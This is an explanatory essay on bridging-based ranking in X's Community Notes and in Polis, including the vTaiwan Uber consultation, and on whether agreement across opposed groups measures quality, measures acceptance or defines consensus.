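# Bridging-based ranking: is agreement across opposed groups evidence of quality or a definition of consensus?

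## What is bridging-based ranking, and what could its verdict mean?

Bridging-based ranking orders items, such as social media posts, policy proposals or fact-checking notes, by how much people who usually disagree with one another approve of them. An item that only one group likes ranks low, however large that group is. The social media company X uses such a ranking to decide which user-written notes to show under misleading posts, and organisers of public consultations in Taiwan have used another to look for common ground on matters such as the regulation of Uber. Projects that collect public views on how AI systems should behave have since adopted the scores. The people who run these systems call the winning items "helpful", "common ground" or "the consensus", terms that do not all mean the same thing.

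### Two statements and a thousand voters

Suppose 1,000 people fall into two groups, one of 700 and one of 300, that tend to vote against each other. Statement A gets agreement from 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller, which is 665 plus 120 people, or 78.5% overall. Statement B gets 75% in both groups, which is 525 plus 225 people, or 75% overall. A majority ranking puts A first, while a bridging ranking puts B first because most of the smaller group did not agree with A.

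The simplest bridging score is max-min agreement, which Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, define as the lowest agreement rate that a statement receives in any group:

a_min(s) = min { a(s, G) : G a group }

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.75. The consultation tool Polis multiplies the groups' rates together instead, which gives roughly 0.38 for A and 0.56 for B, so in this case both scores pick the same winner.

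Choosing B leaves more people who do not agree, 250 compared with 215 for A. Max-min agreement also ignores the size of the groups. If the smaller group shrank from 300 people to 30, B would still win, even though 93% of everyone would agree with A. Whether ignoring group size is a strength or a defect depends on what the score is for.

The result also depends on who defines the groups. Organisers can fix them in advance, such as by nationality or religion, or an algorithm can infer them from past votes. Konya and colleagues used both methods when they looked for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. They computed max-min agreement across demographic groups, but each extra group made a low minimum more likely. One subgroup's low rate, perhaps wrongly predicted, could rule out a statement that bridged the divide they cared about. So they added a second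 list of statements, chosen with the algorithm that X uses.

### A remedy for division

YourView, an Australian forum for debating policy, used a version of bridging-based ranking from 2012, before the practice had that name. According to *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), each participant had a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Support from credible opponents counted for more, much as links from well-linked pages do in a search engine. For each proposal, YourView published both the raw percentage in favour and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most credible participants the most weight. The name "Public Wisdom" may reflect a view that approval from opponents is a sign of good judgement as well as broad appeal.

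Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at Harvard's Belfer Center, used the term "bridging-based ranking" in a February 2022 blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?*, which he expanded into a report that May. He was criticising engagement-based ranking, the method common in social media feeds, which puts first whatever the software predicts a user will click on, comment on or keep watching. In the example above, 180 members of the smaller group did not agree with statement A. If many of them write angry replies, those replies count in A's favour. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues also point out in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) that engagement counts actions, not people, so a few extreme but busy users can dominate the result.

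In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that this creates a feedback loop. Divisive material attracts attention, the ranking gives it more, and politicians and journalists who need attention learn to produce it. He called this effect centrifugal and wanted feeds to have a centripetal effect instead, for example by rewarding an article on immigration that helps opposing sides understand each other. He acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much division recommendation systems cause.

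Ovadya and Thorburn later described the goal as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They consider approval from opposed groups, which they call diverse approval, one promising sign that an item serves this goal, but say that evidence for its validity is limited. Diverse approval requires only that the groups react positively, even if they share no belief, so puppy videos would pass easily but might do nothing for political debate.

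Accuracy is a secondary concern in this early work. Ovadya remarked in 2022 that Twitter's experiment suggested bridging "may even help identify misinformation". A year later he and Thorburn wrote that approval from an unexpected source "is thought to correlate with accuracy", and they warned that bridging may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding. The first critics also focused on social division rather than accuracy. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, understood the proposal as a plan to favour content that narrows social divisions, and objected to it for that reason. Ovadya conceded that a heavy-handed version might stifle activism, and called for research on telling constructive conflict from destructive conflict.

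### Community Notes and Polis

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Users write notes on posts they think may be misleading, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under an early rule, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". One large faction can meet such a rule almost alone. If 900 of 1,000 raters belong to it, a note with 95% support there and 40% among the rest reaches 89.5%. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) presents the replacement, an algorithm that estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and scores a note by the approval that raters' viewpoints and leniency do not explain. It was developed while Ovadya was writing his report, which cites Birdwatch as an early example of bridging-based ranking. Meta announced its own programme on January 7, 2025, and ended third-party fact-checking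 in the United States, according to its Oversight Board. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

Polis is an open-source web tool, first developed in 2012, for consulting large numbers of people. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software sorts participants by their votes into two to five opinion groups and gives each statement a group-aware consensus score, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report its use in Taiwan for consultations on Uber, Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the nonconsensual sharing of sexual images. They describe the output as "a kind of emergent map, generated by the population being mapped", which decision-makers can use in later stages of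 their work.

A rater judges whether a note gives useful context for a post, while a Polis participant who clicks "agree" reports their own opinion. The two systems process these votes in similar enough ways that it is easy to apply an interpretation of one system's results to the other's without noticing.

### Three readings of a high score

Suppose statement B is a note under a photo of a flooded street, and it says the photo was taken in 2015. Three-quarters of each group rate the note helpful.

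On the quality reading, this agreement is fallible evidence that the note has a quality that doesn't depend on the votes, in this case a correct date. The score is wrong if the photographer took the picture in another year. Wojcik and colleagues clearly have this reading in mind for part of their work. They want notes that broad audiences find helpful and that are also "objectively informative", meaning that they improve readers' understanding of a post's core claims. They worry that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, a worry that assumes a vote of "helpful" can be mistaken. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a harsher case, in which people on the left and on the right share a prejudice against the same minority, so a statement of that prejudice would bridge them very well. The quality can also be something other than accuracy. When Ovadya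 and Thorburn treat diverse approval as a sign that an item will build trust, they too are using votes as evidence of something that the votes don't determine.

On the measurement reading, the score estimates what members of every group would accept. The score is wrong if a group's members reject the statement once all of them are asked. The year of the flood does not affect whether the score is right. Estimates can be wrong because nobody votes on every statement. In the dialogues with peacebuilders, software inferred the votes that participants had not cast, and Konya and colleagues computed each group's agreement from the cast and inferred votes together. A language model then condensed the best-scoring statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed the wording, and the participants voted on the results, which won at least 84% agreement on every side. This final vote makes sense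 as a check on whether people accept what the process has attributed to them.

If the score defines consensus, then any statement that passes the test is the consensus, and the result can be wrong only if the procedure was breached, for example by fake accounts or a miscount. This seems natural for an election, where the winner is whichever candidate the rules pick out from the valid votes, but odd for the date of a photograph. Small and colleagues come close to this reading when they say that their score helps protect people from the tyranny of the majority. They are praising the rule as fair, and it could be fair even if it detected nothing. But they also talk of a map, which suggests measurement, because a map can be inaccurate.

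### The trial and the fair bet

John Rawls supplied the vocabulary for this difference. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he calls a procedure imperfect when there is an independent standard for the right outcome but no feasible method that is sure to reach it. His example is the criminal trial. A court should convict a defendant if and only if they committed the offence, and whether they did does not depend on the court's proceedings. Rules of evidence can make the right verdict likely but cannot guarantee it, so a court may convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the law with care.

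A pure procedure has no such independent standard. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets. If people gamble voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then whatever distribution of money they end up with is fair. Rawls adds that the gamblers must actually place the bets. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair gambling, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

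On the definition reading, bridging is a pure procedure. On the quality and measurement readings, it is an imperfect one, because the score can be wrong about the flood on the quality reading and about what the voters think on the measurement reading. A single score can therefore be right on one of these two readings and wrong on the other. If three-quarters of each group sincerely accept a false date, the score measures their agreement correctly even though the note is false.

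Rawls's condition about placing the bets applies to inferred votes. On the measurement reading, filling in missing votes is an ordinary statistical technique, judged by how well it predicts. It is much harder to defend on the definition reading, because a predicted vote resembles a bet that nobody placed. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, also concedes in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. Two reasonable methods may produce different groups and so different winners. If the procedure defines the consensus, the choice of method is part of that definition, and organisers need to justify it before they see the result.

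Whether people should act on a score is a separate question. Courts imprison people on verdicts that everyone knows can be wrong, and X can likewise use a score to decide which notes appear without assuming that the score makes them accurate. An imperfect procedure can be final for practical purposes, but it can't make a wrong answer right, so there has to be some way to reopen a case.

The readings differ in what new information could change the score. Suppose that the original image file turns up and shows that the flood happened in 2021. On the quality reading, the file outweighs the raters' agreement because it is better evidence. On the measurement reading, the file changes nothing, but a fuller poll in which only 40% of the smaller group accepted the note would overturn the score. On the definition reading, neither the file nor the poll changes the result, because the score was never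 evidence for anything. On this reading, designers who dislike an outcome have to show that someone broke the rules or admit that they are replacing the consensus with their own judgement.

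## How does Community Notes turn ratings into a verdict of "helpful"?

Wojcik and colleagues wanted their algorithm to select notes that are both "objectively informative" and helpful to a broad range of users. A well-sourced note can meet the first aim but fail the second if it sounds so combative that many readers dismiss it. The 2022 algorithm calculated its results from the ratings alone, without using the note's text or links.

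In a later interview, *The Making of Community Notes* (2024), Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, explained why the team expected ratings to be enough. He said that people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is also very accurate. This is the quality reading, supported by a claim about human behaviour. Keith Coleman, the head of product, put more weight on how readers respond. He saw little point in showing a correct note that will not inform people, and thought that a note people find biased could reduce trust in the whole system. On whether an obvious joke needs a note, he said the team follows "what seems like humanity's preference", which is closer to the measurement reading.

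### The model

The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a technique common in systems that recommend films or products. Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and later versions enter 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". Most cells are empty. In the early data, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

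r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the global mean, a baseline for how readily raters approve of notes. The term i_u is the leniency of rater u, and i_n is the note intercept. The last term multiplies the rater's polarity factor by the note's, which raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

Nobody tells the algorithm which raters are on the left or the right. It adjusts all these numbers together until they minimise a loss, summed over the ratings that exist:

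Σ [ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²) ]

The first part is the squared prediction error. The rest are penalties that keep the numbers small, because with so few ratings many different solutions would fit almost equally well. Raters who approve of the same notes end up with similar polarity factors, and which side comes out positive is arbitrary.

Each person gets only one polarity factor. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. The single factor seems to follow politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared it with political ideology data from 13 countries and found that it captures the main line of division. But the factor summarizes rating habits, and a note that bridges the main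 divide may leave people just as split along another.

The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as polarity factors. When either could explain the same ratings, the model favors polarity, so a note gets a high intercept only if polarity cannot account for its approval. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one, given the risk to the community and its reputation.

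The note's intercept then determines the verdict. The 2022 version labelled a note "currently rated helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40, "currently rated not helpful" if it was −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" if it was in between.

### Ten raters and one note

To illustrate how these numbers work, suppose the global mean is 0.5, every rater has leniency 0 and a polarity of either +1 or −1, and the penalty counts once per rating, as in the formula above. That leaves only the note's own two numbers unknown.

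Suppose ten raters from the same side all approve. Each rating is 0.5 above the global mean, and the intercept i and the note's polarity f must share that 0.5 between them. The loss per rating is

(0.5 − i − f)² + 0.15i² + 0.03f²

At the minimum, 0.15i = 0.03f, so the polarity f is five times the intercept i. Solving gives i = 0.5 / 6.15, or about 0.08, and f of about 0.41. If both penalties were 0.03, i and f would each be about 0.25.

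If five raters on each side approve instead, a positive polarity would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it for the other by the same amount, so f is 0. The intercept alone must account for the ratings, and it comes to 0.5 / 1.15, or about 0.43.

| Ratings | Note polarity | Note intercept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful from one side | 0.41 | 0.08 | Needs more ratings |
| 9 helpful from one side, 1 helpful from the other | 0.11 | 0.36 | Needs more ratings |
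| 8 helpful from one side, 2 helpful from the other | 0.05 | 0.41 | Helpful |
| 5 helpful from each side | 0 | 0.43 | Helpful |
| 5 helpful from one side, 5 not helpful from the other | 0.49 | 0 | Needs more ratings |

Two approving opponents out of ten are enough here, so the model does not require equal numbers from each side, but it does require near-unanimity. The note about the flooded street, which three-quarters of each group rated helpful, would score only about 0.21 and stay hidden. The note that passed the old 84% rule, with support from 95% of a faction of 900 and 40% of the other 100 raters, would score about 0.14.

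Raters' leniency also affects the note's intercept. If all ten raters in the five-and-five case had a leniency of 0.2, their approval would be less surprising, and the intercept would drop to 0.26.

The cut-offs are asymmetrical. In this example, ten rejections from one side give a note an intercept of −0.081, just low enough for "not helpful", so one side could get a note rejected on its own even though it could never have got it published on its own. X's code has since used a lower cut-off for notes with strong polarity, which makes one-sided rejection much harder.

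The last row of the table also shows why the label "needs more ratings" can be misleading. That note would stay at 0 however many more ratings it received in the same pattern. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the category includes both notes that too few people have rated and notes that have failed to pass for other reasons.

### The second pass

The algorithm fits the model twice. The first fit includes every rater with at least ten ratings and every note with at least five, and gives each note a provisional verdict. The algorithm then drops raters whose ratings match those verdicts poorly, "to prevent very low-quality users from influencing note scoring", as Wojcik and colleagues put it. The second fit uses only the remaining raters and produces the final verdicts.

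To stay in the calculation, a rater must have matched the provisional verdict in at least 66% of their ratings that count, so someone with ten such ratings can disagree with it three times but not four. A rating counts if the note's provisional verdict is helpful or not helpful, and if the rating was among the note's first five and came within 48 hours of the note being written. Raters could not copy a known result because Twitter published the ratings data with a 48-hour delay and gave no note a label before its fifth rating.

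Raters who also write notes must meet two more conditions once their notes have enough ratings. They need at least five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one, and their notes' average intercept must be at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

The share of raters who remain in the final calculation can be much smaller when the minimum activity rules are included. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) reran the scoring on English-language notes from the seven months after Twitter dropped the 84% rule on February 28, 2022 (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). About one in six of the people who had rated a note remained (2,171 of 12,813).

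The filter treats disagreement with the provisional verdict as a sign of poor judgement, which makes sense if the verdicts are mostly right about the notes. A pollster who wanted to know what people accept would have no such reason to discard respondents for giving unusual answers. Whether X is justified in discarding raters this way depends on whether the score is meant to measure a note's quality or how widely people accept it.

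Since September 2022, contributors have also had a personal reason to match the verdict. Their Rating Impact score rises when their rating agrees with a note's eventual status and falls when it does not, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing the Auditors* that this rule rests on the assumption that consensus is a reliable stand-in for truth. They estimated raters' polarity factors before and after the change and found that those on the smaller side had moved towards the centre, with their average distance from zero falling from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their polarity match with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

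Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Bertani and colleagues found a similar drift in the months after February 2022, before Rating Impact existed, and interpret it as a decline in polarization. Neither change was randomised, and the platform was growing and changing in other ways at the time. Polarity factors alone don't show whether a rater has become fairer to opponents or has learned to guess the verdict. Guessing would weaken agreement as evidence of quality, because it adds approvals without adding evidence about the note.

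### What X has added since 2022

X still uses the basic equation but has added a good deal to it. The ranking guide of Community Notes (2025), as updated that March, describes several versions of the model running side by side on different subsets of the data. A Core model covers countries where the programme is well established, and separate scoring covers areas where it has recently launched. Topic models, which cover notes on particular subjects, leave out the rater filter because it would leave too few ratings in these smaller datasets for a confident prediction. The same person's rating may therefore count in one model and not in another.

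Some additions to the algorithm give extra weight to warnings. Raters can tag a note as "Incorrect", and the algorithm estimates how likely each rater is to use that tag. If the tag is surprisingly common among raters who were unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score to pass and may be blocked altogether. This is the scoring's most direct measure of accuracy, though it still relies on raters' judgment. Another matrix factorization measures agreement that a note is harassing or abusive.

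A rule added in February 2025 compares the two sides more directly. If each side of the polarity scale has at least three raters, the rule marks a note as not helpful when the average rating on each side is 0.4 or less and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less. Averages of 0.35 and 0.20 would meet this test.

X has also tried to stop notes from appearing and then vanishing. According to Community Notes, every note that reaches the helpful standard now waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. A separate model, trained on the histories of earlier notes, predicts whether the note will lose its status and can extend the wait to 180 minutes. Its inputs include sudden bursts of ratings and how other notes on the same post were received. This model can only delay the verdict, which still comes from the matrix factorization.

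Community Notes has more recently announced a trial of another scoring method, the "Gaussian Model", and a safeguard against coordinated rating. The safeguard takes a note that would otherwise be rated helpful and compares its score with its score among randomly sampled raters.

All this makes the system harder to describe, but X publishes both the code and the ratings, so outsiders can try to reproduce its results. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2025) reproduced the official status of 99.7% of the notes in its sample. Such a check can show whether X followed its procedure, but not whether the verdicts were right.

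### What is the intercept?

In the equation, μ + i_n is the rating that the model predicts from someone with no leniency and no polarity. Wojcik and colleagues describe the intercept, i_n, as the "helpfulness" that viewpoints and leniency don't explain. Anything that appeals to both sides can contribute to it, including accuracy, clear writing, a polite tone or a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

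Researchers describe this remainder differently. Chuai and colleagues say it indicates how broadly raters judge a note to be useful, which is a fact about raters. Bertani and colleagues call it the note's latent quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also call it note quality. They say there is no ground truth for it, and that truth labels are hard to assign without drawing criticism from one or both political camps. The second claim is weaker, since people can argue about the year of a photograph that has a definite date. Goyal and colleagues do assume that each note has a "true, unobserved quality", and they want the estimate to approach it as ratings accumulate. In Rawls's terms, they have an imperfect procedure, with a right answer that they cannot look up.

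They object that the standard model treats raters as equally informative once it has allowed for leniency and polarity. Subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the polarity term from a rating leaves that rater's contribution to the intercept. The standard model in effect averages these remainders, so someone who rates at random influences the average as much as someone who checks every source.

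Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, ρ_u, which they call quality sensitivity:

r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

The standard model is the special case in which ρ_u is 1 for everyone. ρ_u measures how strongly a rater's remainders rise and fall with the intercepts of the notes they rated. Raters whose remainders follow the intercepts keep or gain influence, while those who rate at random lose it. The algorithm alternates between estimating each rater's ρ_u from the intercepts and recalculating the intercepts using the ρ_u values as weights. A penalty pulls ρ_u towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence.

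Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters had weights near 1, but the weight at the 99th percentile was 1.45, about three times the 0.48 at the 1st percentile. A rater's sensitivity seems to be stable. When the researchers split each rater's history at random and estimated a simpler version of the sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings.

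In practice, the new model can score notes sooner because it needs fewer ratings. For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, Goyal and colleagues estimated the intercept from small samples of those ratings and compared it with the estimate from a model trained on data up to two days later. The new model matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. At the top of that range, it needed about 96 ratings, compared with 160 for the standard model.

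"Accuracy" here means agreement with a later estimate by the same model. Goyal and colleagues point out that a consistently wrong model could still do well on this test if it reached its wrong answer quickly. Their standard model is also simpler than X's system. It has no rater filter, and it sets all the penalties to 0.02, so it lacks the fivefold difference that keeps one-sided approval out of the intercept. The saving over X's actual system could therefore be smaller or larger.

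To address self-agreement, they also simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they had set. With 30% of the raters unreliable, the new model reduced the error in estimated quality from 0.194 to 0.143. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also tests the algorithm on simulated notes, each assigned a true helpfulness and a true bias. Such simulations can show whether an algorithm finds quality in ratings that contain it, but not whether real ratings contain it, because the researchers built quality into the simulated ones.

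Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight raters by how stable the unexplained part of their ratings is, so that a consistent dissenter could keep their influence. Goyal and colleagues reject this general approach because it favours predictable raters, and polarity explains nearly everything a strict partisan does. In X's data, weights of this kind rose sharply with the strength of a rater's polarity. But their own method can penalise an expert who spots an error that raters on both sides have missed. Her disagreement has nothing to do with polarity, so it counts against her sensitivity. Goyal and colleagues reply that she will have a high weight once later ratings vindicate her, assuming that the intercept moves towards her view as the true information spreads.

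That assumption is the quality reading. The equation alone would fit the measurement reading just as well, with the intercept as a rough index of broad approval, but the treatment of raters is harder to explain that way. X's filter removes raters for failing to match the verdict, and quality-sensitive weighting reduces their influence for the same reason. Both make sense only if the verdict is usually right about something other than those raters' opinions, and neither calculation can check that it is. If two notes give different years for the same flood and receive the same ratings from the same people, they get the same intercept, even though at most one year is right. To find out whether the selected notes informed anyone, Wojcik and colleagues had to survey Twitter users.

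## How does Polis find groups and score statements?

Polis also works from votes alone. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*, the software does no language processing, so it treats a statement in Chinese the same as one in English. Community Notes represents disagreement by giving each rater a position on a line, while Polis puts each participant into a group. Every Polis score depends on where the boundaries between groups fall.

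### From votes to a map

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a short prompt and, usually, a few statements to start the voting. Participants vote on one statement at a time. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's, which the designers hope will discourage trolling. About ten times as many people vote as write statements.

The software picks the next statement at random, giving some statements more weight than others. In the version that Small and colleagues describe, a statement gets more weight if many people agree with it, if votes on it help to tell participants apart, or if it is new, and less if many people pass on it. Other things being equal, a new statement with no votes has about 20 times the weight of one with 15 votes.

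The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. Few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.4. Polis leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

In a conversation with 98 statements, this represents each participant as a list of 98 numbers. Principal components analysis (PCA) reduces each list to a few scores while keeping as much of the variation between participants as possible. The first score is a weighted combination of a participant's votes, with the weights chosen to make scores vary most across participants. Each later score does the same for the variation that remains. Polis uses two of these scores as coordinates on a map, where people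 who vote alike appear close together.

Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who have voted on few statements look like moderates. Someone who has voted on 10 of the 98 statements has 88 average values in their row, so they land near the centre whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by √(98/10), or about 3.1. Small and colleagues chose the square root after tests in which the plain ratio pushed people too far out. They also disclosed a bug that had weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

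### From the map to groups

Polis then divides the map using k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data sent to the display, and then combines them into two to five opinion groups.

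The software chooses K by calculating a silhouette coefficient for each possible value. The coefficient compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to other groups. The software picks the value with the highest coefficient, but it changes the display only after picking the same value four times in a row. Since K is never 1, Polis reports at least two groups even when participants hardly disagree.

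The Computational Democracy Project calls k-means old and simple, and accepts that it can find only a limited range of patterns because its results are predictable and easy to interpret. The map also limits which groups k-means can find. In the Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the horizontal axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the vertical axis 6.2%, leaving out almost 72%. Much of that may be noise, but k-means could not have found any real division within it.

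The groups have no names. Polis shows what a group stands for by finding statements that the group's members are much more likely to agree with than everyone else is. If 80% of the group and 20% of everyone else agree with a statement, the ratio is 4.

### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group G is to agree with statement s, and multiplies the estimates together:

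P(G, s) = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of votes)

GAC(s) = P(G₁, s) × P(G₂, s) × … , with one factor for each group

Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The averages that fill the empty cells affect the map, and therefore the groups, but this formula doesn't include them. Leaving them out is stricter than the rule in the dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which counted predicted votes towards each group's agreement rate.

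The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimates for small counts. A group that has not voted on a statement gets an estimate of one half, which real votes gradually outweigh. The smoothing is mild. If five people vote in each of two groups and all of them agree, the statement scores (6/7)², or 0.73. A statement with 85 agreements out of 100 votes in each group scores (86/102)², or 0.71, and ranks lower despite having far more votes.

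The number of groups has a larger effect. Without the smoothing, a statement that 85% of each of two groups agrees with scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. If the software splits the same voters into three groups, each still at 85%, the score falls to 0.61, and with five groups to 0.44, although no one has changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* notes that the metric "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like".

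If every statement lost the same proportion of its score, the ranking would stay the same, and only fixed cut-offs and comparisons between conversations would become unreliable. That already matters to anyone who adopts the score, as the AI company Anthropic later did. But splitting a group can also change which statement scores higher. Suppose statement C gets 80% agreement in each of two groups, while statement D gets 90% in one and 72% in the other, and one of the groups then splits into halves that vote alike.

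| Groups | GAC of C | GAC of D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.640 | 0.648 | D |
| Group that likes D more, split in half | 0.512 | 0.583 | D |
| Group that likes D less, split in half | 0.512 | 0.467 | C |

Splitting a group makes its agreement rate count twice. Max-min agreement doesn't fall just because there are more groups, and it ranks C first in all three cases, with 0.80 against 0.72. It still depends on where the group boundaries are, because splitting a group at 85% into halves at 95% and 75% can lower the minimum.

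The two scores also treat uneven support differently. The Computational Democracy Project says GAC will tend to favour options with 70–80% support in every group over options that a couple of large groups want. One group's firm opposition can keep a statement's score low, since 5% agreement in any group, however small, limits the product to 0.05 or less. When opposition is milder, high agreement in another group can compensate. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, just above the 0.56 for a statement with 75% in both. Max-min agreement ranks the second statement clearly higher, at 0.75 against 0.60.

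*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example in which max-min agreement favours statements that almost nobody supports. In it, 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats vote as solid blocs, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other on a couple of issues. Those issues have 1% agreement in both groups, so max-min ranks them above every party position, which has 100% in one group and 0% in the other. GAC with Polis's smoothing ranks them the other way round, giving a party position about 0.01 and the pair's statement about 0.0004. Neither statement is common ground. Any ranking has a top item, so organisers need to check its agreement rates before they call it a consensus.

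### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis began in 2015 with vTaiwan, a public consultation process run by the Taiwanese government and volunteers from the civic technology network g0v. On vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: private cars carrying passengers"), participants were asked whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. They had to begin each statement with "I feel" and could not ask questions. According to a note, the aim was to find opinions shared by several sides, not to count how many people held each one.

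Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Polis also dropped people who cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. These participants formed two groups, one in favour of Uber and similar services and one against.

Both groups supported fair regulation, compulsory liability insurance and better taxi services. One statement was that the government should respond to Uber by improving taxi supervision, so that taxi drivers and passengers could enjoy the same quality of service. It had 95% support across all groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a web page that collects accounts of the case. Wording affected support. The group opposed to Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners"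 but accepted that taxi services could improve, a milder claim that is easier to agree with.

The organisers took the results to a public meeting on August 27, 2015, with officials, Uber and taxi companies. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that the shared statements settled little. Audrey Tang, the civic technologist who presented the results, said some of the six joint recommendations contradicted one another, "but regardless, these are people's thoughts". The transport ministry considered the existing taxi licensing system open to newcomers and said Taiwan's cities had too many taxis. Uber, speaking after the ministry, cited 80–90% support for new regulations as a reason to write rules suited to private cars. A later speaker acknowledged that 80% of people did not consider Uber drivers to be employees, but said this was a question for the law, not public opinion. The chair described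 the process so far as "stage zero opinion collection".

In its own analysis of the poll, Uber reported that 81% of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Uber partly attributed the gap to non-users' misunderstandings. That may be true, but the votes can't be used to confirm it because they record only who trusts Uber, not whether that trust is justified.

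Officials then combined concessions with enforcement. Tang later listed points of "ratified consensus", including that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, while only yellow taxis could pick up passengers on the street. These points are more specific than the statements that had united the two groups, which suggests that much of the detail was settled after the vote. In another account, Tang summarised the consensus as a duty to pay taxes, display registration and provide insurance, and said that UberX "did not yet meet these promises".

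In March 2016, the government was insisting that Uber pay tax and meet its responsibility to consumers (Liao, 2016, *Executive Yuan urges Uber to pay taxes*). Fortune (2016) reported in August that Taiwan's Investment Commission was about to order Uber out of the market for presenting itself as an information technology business. In December, Fortune reported a law that raised the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. The cabinet said policymakers had reached a consensus on the increase, while Uber called it a rushed decision "taken without consultation". By 2019, Tang was discussing with an Uber executive how rental-car drivers working with the company could qualify for a taxi licence (SayIt, 2019, *Meeting with Amit Jain*).

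The demands for tax and insurance match what both groups had supported, but it is hard to say how much the poll contributed. A questioner at the 2015 meeting recalled that the ministry had already classed Uber as a taxi service in July 2014. vTaiwan lists the regulation of Uber among its accomplishments and says 80% of its 26 cases up to February 2018 led to "decisive government action". That figure doesn't show what the government would have done without the consultations. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan.

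### What the makers say a high score means

Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, write that the map has served as "an input to subsequent processes". They see this use as relatively safe. The main risk they name is that the map may be incomplete or biased by the sample, which are both ways a measurement can go wrong. Their remedies also treat the map as a measurement. They suggest adding random samples balanced by demographic group, and letting participants sign off on the results if they feel properly represented.

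The Uber consultation did not use a random sample. Organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach people of different regions and genders. Small and colleagues compare the turnout favourably with that of opinion polls, but the 1,238 participants were volunteers, who can differ from the wider population in ways that a random sample of that size would not. The agreement rates therefore describe the participants well but may not describe the Taiwanese public as accurately.

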